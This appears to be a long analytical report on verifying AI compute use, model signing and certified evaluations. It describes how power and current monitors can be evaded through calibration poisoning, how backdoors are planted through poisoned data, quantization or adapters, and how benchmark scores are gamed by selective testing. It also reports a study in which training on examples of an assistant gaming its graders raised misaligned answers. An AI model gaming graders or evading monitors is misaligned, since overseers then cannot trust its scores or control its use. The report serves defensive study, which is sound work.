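chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

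Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. The verifier has to estimate what an efficient operator would achieve. If a declared job would take 4 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation but the operator reaches 50 percent, the job takes 3.2 million, leaving 800,000 chip-hours for other work. An operator can also exaggerate the declared work by claiming to have run the same job twice or by padding the program with calculations that never run. The verifier should therefore look for duplicates and padding and assume high utilisation, although that assumption will sometimes cast suspicion on operators who are merely inefficient.

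Accounting for computation also makes forgery harder, because a verifier who knows roughly how much was available can estimate the most a forger could have used to produce a false training record.

### Measuring power and current

Physical sensors could provide evidence that depends less on the operator. A chip's built-in counters record how busy it is, but whoever controls the server can forge or reset them. The verifier can own a power meter on the supply line, and every operation uses some energy.

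The energy used per operation varies greatly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. On an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some values take more energy to multiply than others. An operator can run the declared work in a way that uses little energy, let the verifier assume it used more, and use the difference for hidden work in an 8-bit format at about 0.51 picojoules per operation.

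Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a multiple of that capacity, has to satisfy two limits:

energy: h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time: 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the machine uses when idle, and the 2 comes from 8-bit operations running twice as fast. More declared work lets the operator disguise more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case for the verifier is at h = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16. The meter could then miss hidden work equal to about 116 percent of what the whole machine could do in the declared format.

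This is an upper bound, since an operator may not be able to achieve every favourable condition at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent. The calculation already assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared work and its number format by other means. The bound fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions. If that figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide the equivalent of 5,900. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, so even these restrictions might not be enough.

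The pattern of the current over time reveals more than the total energy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Software learned the current patterns of the declared activities (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle) and flagged anything that did not match. Without any examples of forbidden training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, across five ways of disguising it. When the operator alternated training with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

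The operator can't touch the verifier's probe, but the verifier also needs a reference recording of the declared work, and the operator runs the chip while it is made. The operator could therefore give the monitor a false input during calibration. The monitor sets its alarm threshold so that 5 percent of a calibration recording would exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 in that recording, just over 5 percent of the total, the threshold rose so far that the monitor completely missed the best-disguised training run. The monitor raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem, and it still flagged undisguised training more than 99 percent of the time, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working.

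Inspectors would have to watch the reference recording closely and test the monitor with well-disguised training. They would also need better evidence about false alarms. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. The experiment used one chip, a very small model and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor.

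Earlier detectors, which learned from labelled examples of training, did worse when the training was disguised. One used chip counters and was 98 percent accurate across nine types of GPU, but it caught only 43 percent of one kind of diluted training that it had not learned to recognise. Another measured current and was 97 percent accurate, but it detected only 48 to 88 percent of training under a similar disguise. An additional test raised detection to at least 98 percent. Kimpson did not test that disguise.

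An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm went off just as reliably for non-AI work and for a training run that discarded every update, so inspectors would still have to find out what the chip had done.

### Checking what is in memory

A large model needs a lot of memory while it trains, so a verifier that fills the memory with other data leaves no room for the model. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested this on an Nvidia H100 by filling 60 gigabytes of its memory with incompressible random data and sending it a nonce at unpredictable times. To answer, the chip had to combine the nonce with pieces of data from across the block. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the server's ordinary memory. Loading a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some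 of the data out and caused a detectable delay.

The operator's own chip calculates the answer, so the evidence depends on the timing. Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold or measure error rates, though the two sets of times were far apart. Their design also permits another GPU of the same model to answer, so an operator could keep the random data on a spare chip and relay the challenges to it while the original chip trained. Challenging every chip at the same moment would help, because the operator would then need as many spare chips as busy ones. A permanent 60-gigabyte block of random data would also take up most of the memory that an honest customer had paid for.

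Cankaya suggests occasional memory wiping instead. The verifier fills all of a pod's memory and storage with random data, checks random pieces of it, then lets normal work resume. This should take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the solid-state drives. Wiping can't show what the chips did beforehand, but it would destroy any hidden checkpoints, so anyone training a model in secret would have to start again or get the weights out past the tap.

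This works only if the operator cannot hold the random data on another server. Reading local memory takes up to about 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes at least 1,000, so a device close to the server should be able to detect the difference. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated this. Disconnecting the servers from one another during the wipe would avoid the problem.

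### Inside the chip or outside it

AI chips could also keep the records themselves. In the on-chip scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, each chip signs a certificate stating what code, model and data it used. It also counts its certificates in storage that the operator can't reset, so deleting one would leave a visible gap. With these records, verifiers wouldn't have to infer a calculation from its traffic or power use.

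However, the records then depend entirely on the chip's signing key and software. The operator owns that hardware, and in many cases a company in a rival country designed it. Even leaving aside the memory attacks on TEEs, Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips are good enough. They note that replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, and the makers of these devices can design them for security alone, without having to trade that off against speed.

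The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG) proposal combines features of both. It would put a separate security device next to the AI chips to monitor the data going in and out. Earlier versions emphasised a tamper-proof enclosure around the whole server, which would refuse to run forbidden work. Such a device could enforce rules as well as check compliance, but a country that bought the servers might reasonably worry about who could change the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

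The closer a tap is to the chip, the more it can record and the harder it is to build. Connections between individual AI chips carry around a terabyte per second and use proprietary designs, so tapping them would need new hardware. Connections between servers are more open and carry around 100 gigabytes per second, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A tap there would have to sample the traffic or process it immediately, and it would miss activity inside a server. Cankaya's taps are even further from the chip, so they have less traffic to hash, but more hidden activity has to be ruled out by other means.

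Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation without the others. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and physical sensors combined with reruns. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They warn that a cheater will look for the weakest part of the scheme. That might well be an undeclared data centre, since taps and sensors can't monitor a building that the inspectors don't know about. To find one, the verifier would need to track chips from the factory onwards, inspect suspicious sites, or hear about it from someone who worked there.

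The layers that rely on people are the most ready to use because they need little new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, not counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government could probably run a secret project with a smaller, carefully vetted group. As AI does more of the engineering, that group could shrink further, leaving fewer people who could report the project.

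## Signed model weights that say nothing about behaviour

Anyone can download the files of an open-weight AI model from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where developers share models. A hacker or a dishonest hub could alter the files before they reach the user, and nobody can spot a few changed weights among billions by looking at them. Some developers now sign their models so that users can check that the files are the ones the developer released. But the signature doesn't show whether the model is safe to use, which is usually what users want to know.

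### From a folder of files to a logged signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program hashes each file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs it and saves the signature in a separate file. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. Because one signature covers the whole manifest, the check fails if someone combines genuine weights with a genuine configuration file from a different release.

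Developers can sign with their own long-lived keys, but a thief who steals such a key can sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by having developers log in with an existing account and giving them a certificate that soon expires. It also records each signature in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can delete entries, and the user's software checks for proof that the signature is there. Someone who takes over a developer's account can still produce a valid signature but can't keep it secret, so Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises developers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. This protection works only if somebody watches the log, and it doesn't cover developers who sign with their own keys outside Sigstore.

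Signing models is routine at one large hub, but the tools that would make checking signatures routine seem less mature. Nvidia has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from another industry group. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signs each model with the uploader's account. IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes alpha-stage software that refuses to start unverified models on Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on clusters of servers.

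### These bytes, this signer

The attested fact, A, is that someone able to sign as a particular identity signed this list of hashes, and that the files on the user's disk match that list. The user has to know which identity to expect. IBM, for example, tells users to check for a specific IBM address. Without that check, a stranger's valid signature would also pass.

Signing can stop some real attacks. A model hub, or a hacker who has broken into one, can no longer alter a signed model without detection. Google (2023) cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. Such a model would either fail the check or carry a signature that could be traced to whoever made it.

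If the claim, P, is that the model is safe to use, the linking assumption, L, is much larger. The developer must have trained the model on sound data and tested it well, and the user must run it in the form the developer tested. Many people can make L false, including anyone who contributes training data, anyone who converts the model to another format, and the user's engineers.

Most promoters of signing acknowledge that a signature does not certify a model's behaviour. Google (2025) wrote, when it announced the first stable version of the signing software, that users could trust a signed model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". The Coalition for Secure AI says that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, however, claims that signing helps prevent "model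 or dataset poisoning". A signature can reveal tampering with a finished model, but it cannot reveal that the training data was poisoned before the model was signed.

Nvidia signs its models just before publishing them, so an insider could alter the weights between training and signing. The coalition therefore recommends signing models as early as possible and again at publication.

### Poison that a data audit can miss

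An attacker who gets malicious data into a training set can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The developer may then sign the model without knowing about the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents reliably created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that this result doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

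Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that a careful developer who checks each dataset separately before training can still miss bad data. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so the 5,000 training examples contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these examples alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users, without any instruction about German, and trained another fresh copy on the mixture. That copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt contained another name or no name.

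Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on simple regression. In a stripped-down version, let t be how strongly the model associates German with the number task, and m how strongly it associates German with Michael. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they establish only that

t + m = 1.

Training tends to put most of the weight on t, which has no effect when Michael asks for a short story. The clean examples contain the task without the German, so they add the condition t = 0, which leaves m = 1, the backdoor.

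The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on 970 examples of an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade it. Each example included a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message) telling it to care only about passing. Under that system prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time, about the same as before training. When they replaced 80 percent of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate did not change.

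These models were small, and the size of the effect varied between runs. Training on the poisoned data alone can also sometimes reveal the poison, as when another model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. But the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to secure training by signing datasets as well as models, which Google says it wants to do. Both number datasets could have valid signatures, and an auditor who trained a model on either one alone would probably have approved it.

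### The model that misbehaves once someone shrinks it

Large models often don't fit on an ordinary computer, so users quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A simple method divides each weight w by a step size s, rounds to the nearest whole number, and multiplies by s again:

Q(w) = s × round(w / s).

Quantizing with a step size of 0.1 rounds weights of 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.3. The developer's signature won't match the new files, but the mismatch doesn't indicate tampering, because quantization is routine and many users do it themselves after checking the signature on the original.

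Many different full-precision models round to the same quantized model, so a harmless model and a malicious one can share a quantized version. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, used this to build models that misbehave only after quantization. Their version of StarCoder-3b, a code-writing model, produced secure code in 82.6 percent of tests at full precision but in only 2.8 percent after 8-bit quantization. The original model scored 70.5 percent at full precision, so a user who compared the two at that precision might well have chosen the attacked one for its security. Another of their models inserted the word "McDonald's" into 0.13 percent of its answers before quantization and 74.7 percent after. The attack adds little training time. For the smallest model, the training that hid the bad behaviour took 84 minutes, 18 more than ordinary fine-tuning.

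That attack covered simple rounding methods. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to GGUF, a family of formats. The most widely used GGUF types account for over 70,000 shared models and 100 million downloads. The paper tested three models in nine of these formats. The gap between full-precision and quantized behaviour reached 88.7 percentage points for insecure code and 30.1 points for refusing harmless requests. Often a volunteer converts a model to GGUF and uploads the result for others. The volunteer could sign the converted files in good faith without knowing how they behave.

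One defence is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them. On one attacked model, Egashira and colleagues found an amount of noise that raised the share of secure code after quantization from 18.5 to 97.5 percent with little effect on benchmark scores. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6 percent, and ten times as much ruined the model's ability to write code. The defence is therefore hard to use without knowing which bad behaviour to measure.

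Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, propose a defence that works without knowledge of the attack. It runs ordinary text through the quantized model, measures how each part's output differs from that of the full-precision version, and adds a correction for the largest differences. One attack made a quantized model comply with 88 percent of harmful requests. The correction cut this to 2.4 percent while using about 3 percent more memory, and a larger correction cut it to zero. QuantGuard, an earlier defence, worked about as well on that model but left the rate at 63 percent on another, where both the smaller and larger corrections reduced it to zero. ReQOR also worked against a different kind of quantization attack that largely defeated the earlier methods.

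These are strong results, but the defence uses the full-precision model as a trusted reference. If poisoned data put a backdoor in that model, ReQOR would help preserve it.

### What lies outside the folder

The signing software hashes only the files in the model's folder. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, it skips Git's version-control files by default, as well as any others the user excludes. The documentation describes the skipped files as ones that don't affect the model's behaviour or won't be distributed with it. The user decides whether a file they exclude fits that description.

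Several things that affect a model's behaviour are often outside the signed folder. A chat template arranges a conversation into the layout that the model saw in training. If the template is in the folder, the signature covers it, but an operator can tell the server to use a different one. The operator also writes the system prompt, which can change behaviour a lot. One system prompt made the model that Clarke and colleagues trained on gamed tests behave worse, while another didn't, even though the weights, and therefore any signature on them, were identical. Some models also come with code that runs when a computer loads them. A signature covers that code if it is in the folder, but establishes only that the signer included it.

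Adapters are a harder case. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that specialises a base model for a task, and users often get it from someone other than the base model's developer. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents adapters built to behave well until someone quantizes the base model. One was meant to flag unsafe requests. At full precision, it marked 7.33 percent of prohibited requests in a targeted category as safe, the same as the genuine adapter. With a quantized base model, it marked between 48 and 94 percent as safe, depending on the quantization method, while the genuine adapter never exceeded 10 percent.

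The attacker did not change the base model or need to know exactly how the victim would quantize it. Across three tasks, the adapters still gave the attacker's answer in 40 to 78 percent of targeted cases with 4-bit quantization software that Li and colleagues had not used in training. At 8 bits, the figure was 12 to 16 percent. The base model and the adapter could each have a valid signature and a good test record, because the harm appears only when a user combines them and quantizes the base.

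### Trusting a name

Software usually requests a model by name, in the form Author/ModelName. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows that Hugging Face lets anyone register an author's name after the author has deleted the account. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models, still offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. For each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing hidden code, and gained access to the environment where the service ran it. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

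Users may not notice when an author moves a model to a new account and deletes the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and they keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect breaks and the same request returns the attacker's model. Google began scanning daily for abandoned models after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025.

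This is a stand-in attack, and signatures could prevent it. Software that required the original developer's signing identity, or the exact hash of the model, would have rejected the replacement, but software that accepted a signature from whoever currently owned the name would have let it through. Schemes that tie signatures to hub accounts, as Kaggle's prototype does, therefore need an identifier that the hub never reassigns.

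### Proving history and testing behaviour

The simplest way to cover files outside the manifest is to collect the quantized weights, adapter, chat template, system prompt and serving software in one folder and sign all of it. The server would then refuse to start if someone had replaced the template. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking signatures again immediately before loading a model, which leaves less time for changes after the check. Signing the whole package proves that the operator approved this combination of parts. It provides no evidence about how the combination behaves, since an operator who had unknowingly installed one of Li and colleagues' adapters would sign that too.

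Signed records of each transformation would trace a model's history further back. In-toto is a standard way of writing signed statements about how someone produced a piece of software, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what such statements should contain. In the coalition's general form for a model, identity A attests that process P produced model X from inputs I. For a GGUF file, the record could contain the hash of the original model, the conversion method and the hash of the result. Anyone who doubted the volunteer's record could repeat the conversion and compare hashes, if the software gives the same output every time.

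Some proposals cover more steps. A draft format from SLSA records where an outside component came from and which checks it passed when an organisation accepted it. Sigstore covers only stored model files, so Sharif has proposed an internet standard that would link training data, fine-tuning, quantization and individual outputs in one chain.

All of these records can prove a model's history only if the people signing them are honest. They would make it harder to pass off one model as another, but they would do very little against the quantization attack, because every entry could be true. The attacker did publish the original, and the volunteer did convert it with the standard tool.

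Of these remedies, only retesting the model after conversion provides direct evidence about behaviour. Li and colleagues propose testing an adapter with the same questions on the full-precision and quantized versions of the base model, and rejecting it if quantization introduces too many new errors. With 60 questions for each type of correct answer, this caught the malicious adapters in 99 to 100 percent of trials and rejected genuine ones in at most 4 percent. The operator has to repeat the test whenever the configuration changes. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues recommended that model hubs test quantized versions too, and said that no popular hub was doing this thoroughly at the time.

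A test provides evidence only about the inputs it includes. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 9.5 percent chance of including it. Comparing the original and quantized versions also won't expose a backdoor that is present in both, because Li and colleagues' method counts only the errors that quantization adds. The method therefore works much better against the attack they studied than against poisoned training data.

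Attested training lineage would replace the developer's account of training with a report from hardware. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a record of the input code and data and the resulting weights. PAL\*M, a research system, does this for fine-tuning and quantization. A developer could no longer simply invent a training history, although someone who extracted the hardware's keys still could.

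A lineage record also proves only a model's history. If Clarke and colleagues had kept one while training their German-speaking model, it would correctly have listed two datasets, neither of which looks dangerous. The record may be most useful later, when someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned. A company with reliable lineage records can then find every model that used the dataset, including models that other teams have since fine-tuned or quantized. Without the records, it would have to test each model for a trigger it might not know.

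## Certificates for a test the deployed model did not take

A signature on a model's weights gives no evidence about how the model behaves, so buyers and regulators tend to ask for test results as well. Developers usually report these in a model card, which describes a model's training, intended uses and scores. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card is only a disclosure, with no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it. Researchers have therefore developed ways to certify a score without relying on the developer's word. A certificate can be accurate and still reveal little about the system people are using, because the developer often chooses what to test, how many times to test it and what to deploy afterwards.

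### The parts of a passing score

Suppose the claim, P, is that a chatbot passed a safety evaluation. For this to mean what most people would take it to mean, several things have to be true:

- The developer tested the same weights that now serve users.
- The tested model had the same system prompt, tools and settings as the chatbot.
- The questions cover the dangers that matter, and the model did not see them in training.
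- The grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, judged the answers correctly.
- The developer did not run the test many times and report only the best result.

These details can change a score a lot. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With its weights compressed to 4 bits each, the model scored 51.4 percent, or 57.4 percent if the grader left out answers it couldn't parse. The uncompressed version did somewhat better. They also cite a score of 66.7 percent from prompts that included five worked examples. A developer could honestly report any of these numbers. MMLU isn't a safety test, but there is no reason to think safety tests are less sensitive to such choices.

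### Running the test inside a TEE

Schnabl and colleagues propose running evaluations inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). An auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the grading code. The TEE starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The developer uses the key to send in the model weights, and the auditor uses it to send in the questions and code. Neither can read the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the questions and the code to a single score. The statement goes into a public log.

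The design also covers deployment, when another TEE retrieves the statement from the log, hashes the weights the developer loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. With each answer, it signs a record of the model, prompt, response and score. A user who checks this record knows the answer came from the audited weights, although the developer could still run a different model for users who don't ask for a record.

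An optional quantization step is riskier. Large models may not fit in the TEE, so the developer can have the TEE quantize the model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The developer may then audit the small version and deploy the large one, on the grounds that the audit is a good approximation for the large one. This is reasonable if the developer is honest, but a dishonest one could in principle run the quantization attack in reverse by building a large model that behaves badly but whose small version passes the audit.

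The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and produced fewer than two tokens per second. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of using a GPU, but this appears to leave out the cost of the TEE itself. They list the price of 100,000 tokens as $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 price on a GPU. They expect a version built on GPUs with TEE support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

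Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (*PAL\*M*, 2026) have since built a system with such a GPU, an Nvidia H100 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine. It can certify dataset preparation, summary statistics about a dataset, training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation, single answers and whole conversations. For an evaluation, the signed report contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test questions and the resulting score. Verifiers can link these reports by the model's hash, which should be the same for the model that fine-tuning produced, the model that was evaluated and the model that answered a user.

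Training data presented a particular difficulty. They are often too large for the TEE's protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the operator could alter the disk halfway through. PAL\*M hashes each record d together with its position in the dataset as the software reads it, and multiplies the results:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n).

The multiplication uses modular arithmetic with a 2,048-bit prime, which keeps the result at a fixed size. The order in which the software reads the records doesn't affect the product, but the product changes if the operator edits a record or swaps two of them.

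Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11 percent for common operations. A few of their measurements are slightly higher, and they calculate overhead as a share of the total time, which gives a smaller figure than the usual comparison with the time taken without PAL\*M. With PAL\*M, testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU took 2.6 percent longer than in the same TEE without it if the questions were in protected memory, and 12.6 percent longer if they stayed on disk. Certifying the answer to a single prompt took about three times as long as answering it alone, mostly because the software had to hash the whole model first. Over a conversation of 50 prompts, the extra time fell to about 13 percent. This overhead seems low enough for a formal evaluation.

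PAL\*M's threat model excludes physical attacks, including swapping GPUs and tapping memory as TEE.fail did. Chantasantitam and colleagues verified their protocol with an automated proof tool, but the proof treats the processor and GPU as one trusted unit. If the developer being evaluated also has custody of the server, the excluded attacks include some of the most likely ways to cheat.

### Who decides which measurements count

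A verifier who receives the hash of a set of test questions still has to find out whether the questions are any good. Sadeghi and Stüble addressed a similar problem in 2004 with property attestation. The verifier wants to know whether a machine has some property, which many configurations might share, whereas in ordinary attestation the verifier checks for one expected configuration. Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that a trusted authority supplies a list of reference values, which are the measurements that correspond to the property. The verifier accepts a signed measurement if it is on the list.

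For a safety evaluation, the authority would have to decide that a dataset with a certain hash is an adequate test of, say, whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. It would also have to approve the grading code and choose the passing score. In Attestable Audits, the auditor and regulator make these decisions together before the test. The TEE proves that the developer followed their decisions but gives no evidence that the decisions were right.

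The attested fact, A, is then that a model with this hash got this score on these questions under this code. The linking assumption, L, includes the claim that the authority chose a good test. This is still much better than letting the developer choose, because the authority approves tests in public and other experts can criticise a poor one, at least if they can see the questions.

### Proving a score without special hardware

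Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip or its owner. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for evaluations of arbitrary models. The developer publishes a hash of the secret weights, runs the test, and proves for each question that a model with those weights gave that answer. Another proof can combine the results into one score and keep the individual answers private. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it. Each challenge covers only one answer, but the developer doesn't know which answers users will challenge.

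Combining the results can hide differences between groups. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a system with good overall accuracy can be much less accurate for people who aren't white men. Researchers could find this in the individual answers but not in the total. Attestable Audits has the same disadvantage because it releases only one score.

The main obstacle has been speed. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one inference, meaning one token, by a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters. The prover also needed a 219-gigabyte key. Two years later, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference by Llama-2-7B, a model about 28,000 times larger. At that rate, a test of 500 questions with one proof each would take about 54 hours. Proving a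 long answer can take much longer. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, another system takes 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, so a 400-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

The newest figures are better still, though they come from a system for proving training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights seems to add roughly two minutes per billion parameters, but the developer should need to do this only once per model.

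Memory is another constraint. Most systems build one huge proof for the whole model, and *zkComposer* (2026) found that using more than 16 processor threads gave no further speed-up because the threads were waiting for data. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four vendors' products and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. It estimated that such proofs for frontier models would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. Many safety evaluations now have a model use tools for hours, which would multiply the cost further.

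The March 2026 paper on lightweight proofs proposes an alternative that takes less computation. The prover commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which took 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The verifier can check this in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof is around 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, it reveals some of the weights, and each check covers only a small part of the calculation. This might be a good compromise for a developer who mainly objects to the amount of computation full proofs require.

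Faster proofs would make A easier to establish but would not change L. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verifiable evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### Questions the model has already practised

Training a model on a test is the most familiar way to make the test uninformative. A certificate that the model answered the questions would be correct whether the model had learned the underlying skill or memorised the answers.

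*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled measurement of this. It studies Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Some developers receive far more of the resulting data than others. Singh and colleagues trained models on different proportions of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Increasing the proportion from zero to 70 percent raised the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

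The models were trained on similar questions, not necessarily on the test itself, so some of the gain may be real improvement at answering Arena users. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and, as they disclose, had entered models in the Arena. But the result shows how much a score can depend on data that a certificate of the evaluation doesn't cover.

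The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. Encrypting them for the TEE, as Attestable Audits does, would let an auditor reuse them more safely, but secrecy prevents outside experts from judging the questions. With PAL\*M, a developer could instead run a program inside the TEE that searches the training data for the test questions and certifies the result. However, a simple search would miss paraphrases, as well as practice on similar questions of the kind Singh and colleagues studied.

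### Choosing the questions and the attempts

A developer who chooses the test set can get a high score without training on it. Suppose a model responds safely to 6,000 of 10,000 dangerous requests. The developer could pick 500 of those 6,000, run the model on them again inside a TEE, and receive a genuine certificate for a score close to 100 percent. There seems to be no documented case of this with a cryptographic certificate, but few developers have issued one so far. South and colleagues consider letting developers keep their test sets private and conclude that the results would be "information-free in a vacuum". They see more value in using a private set to compare two models, or in having a regulator run one.

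Repeating the test works even if someone else chooses the questions, provided the results vary from run to run or the developer has several versions to try. If an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 27 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75 percent. The certificate for the successful attempt would be valid, and nobody would see the other 26 unless the developer had to publish them.

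Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The Arena allowed some companies to test many variants and didn't require them to publish every score. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy had covered pre-release testing since March 2024 and that it would state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants. It also argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote on the winning model after its release. This answers the problem of luck well, since new votes will pull a lucky score back down. But the argument would not apply to a one-off safety evaluation, where no new results arrive,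 and it assumes that the variant collecting the new votes is the one people can use.

Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing the score of every submitted model and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. An auditor could enforce a similar rule by supplying encrypted questions for each TEE run. The developer could not then start a run without the auditor, whereas it can practise in private first if the questions are public.

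### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it announced that a version of the model had done very well on LMArena. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the downloadable model noticed that it lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the Arena answers. Meta had entered a different model, tuned for conversation.

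Meta had partly disclosed this by calling the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta did not say that the score didn't apply to the public version. When asked, Meta said that it experimented with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat.

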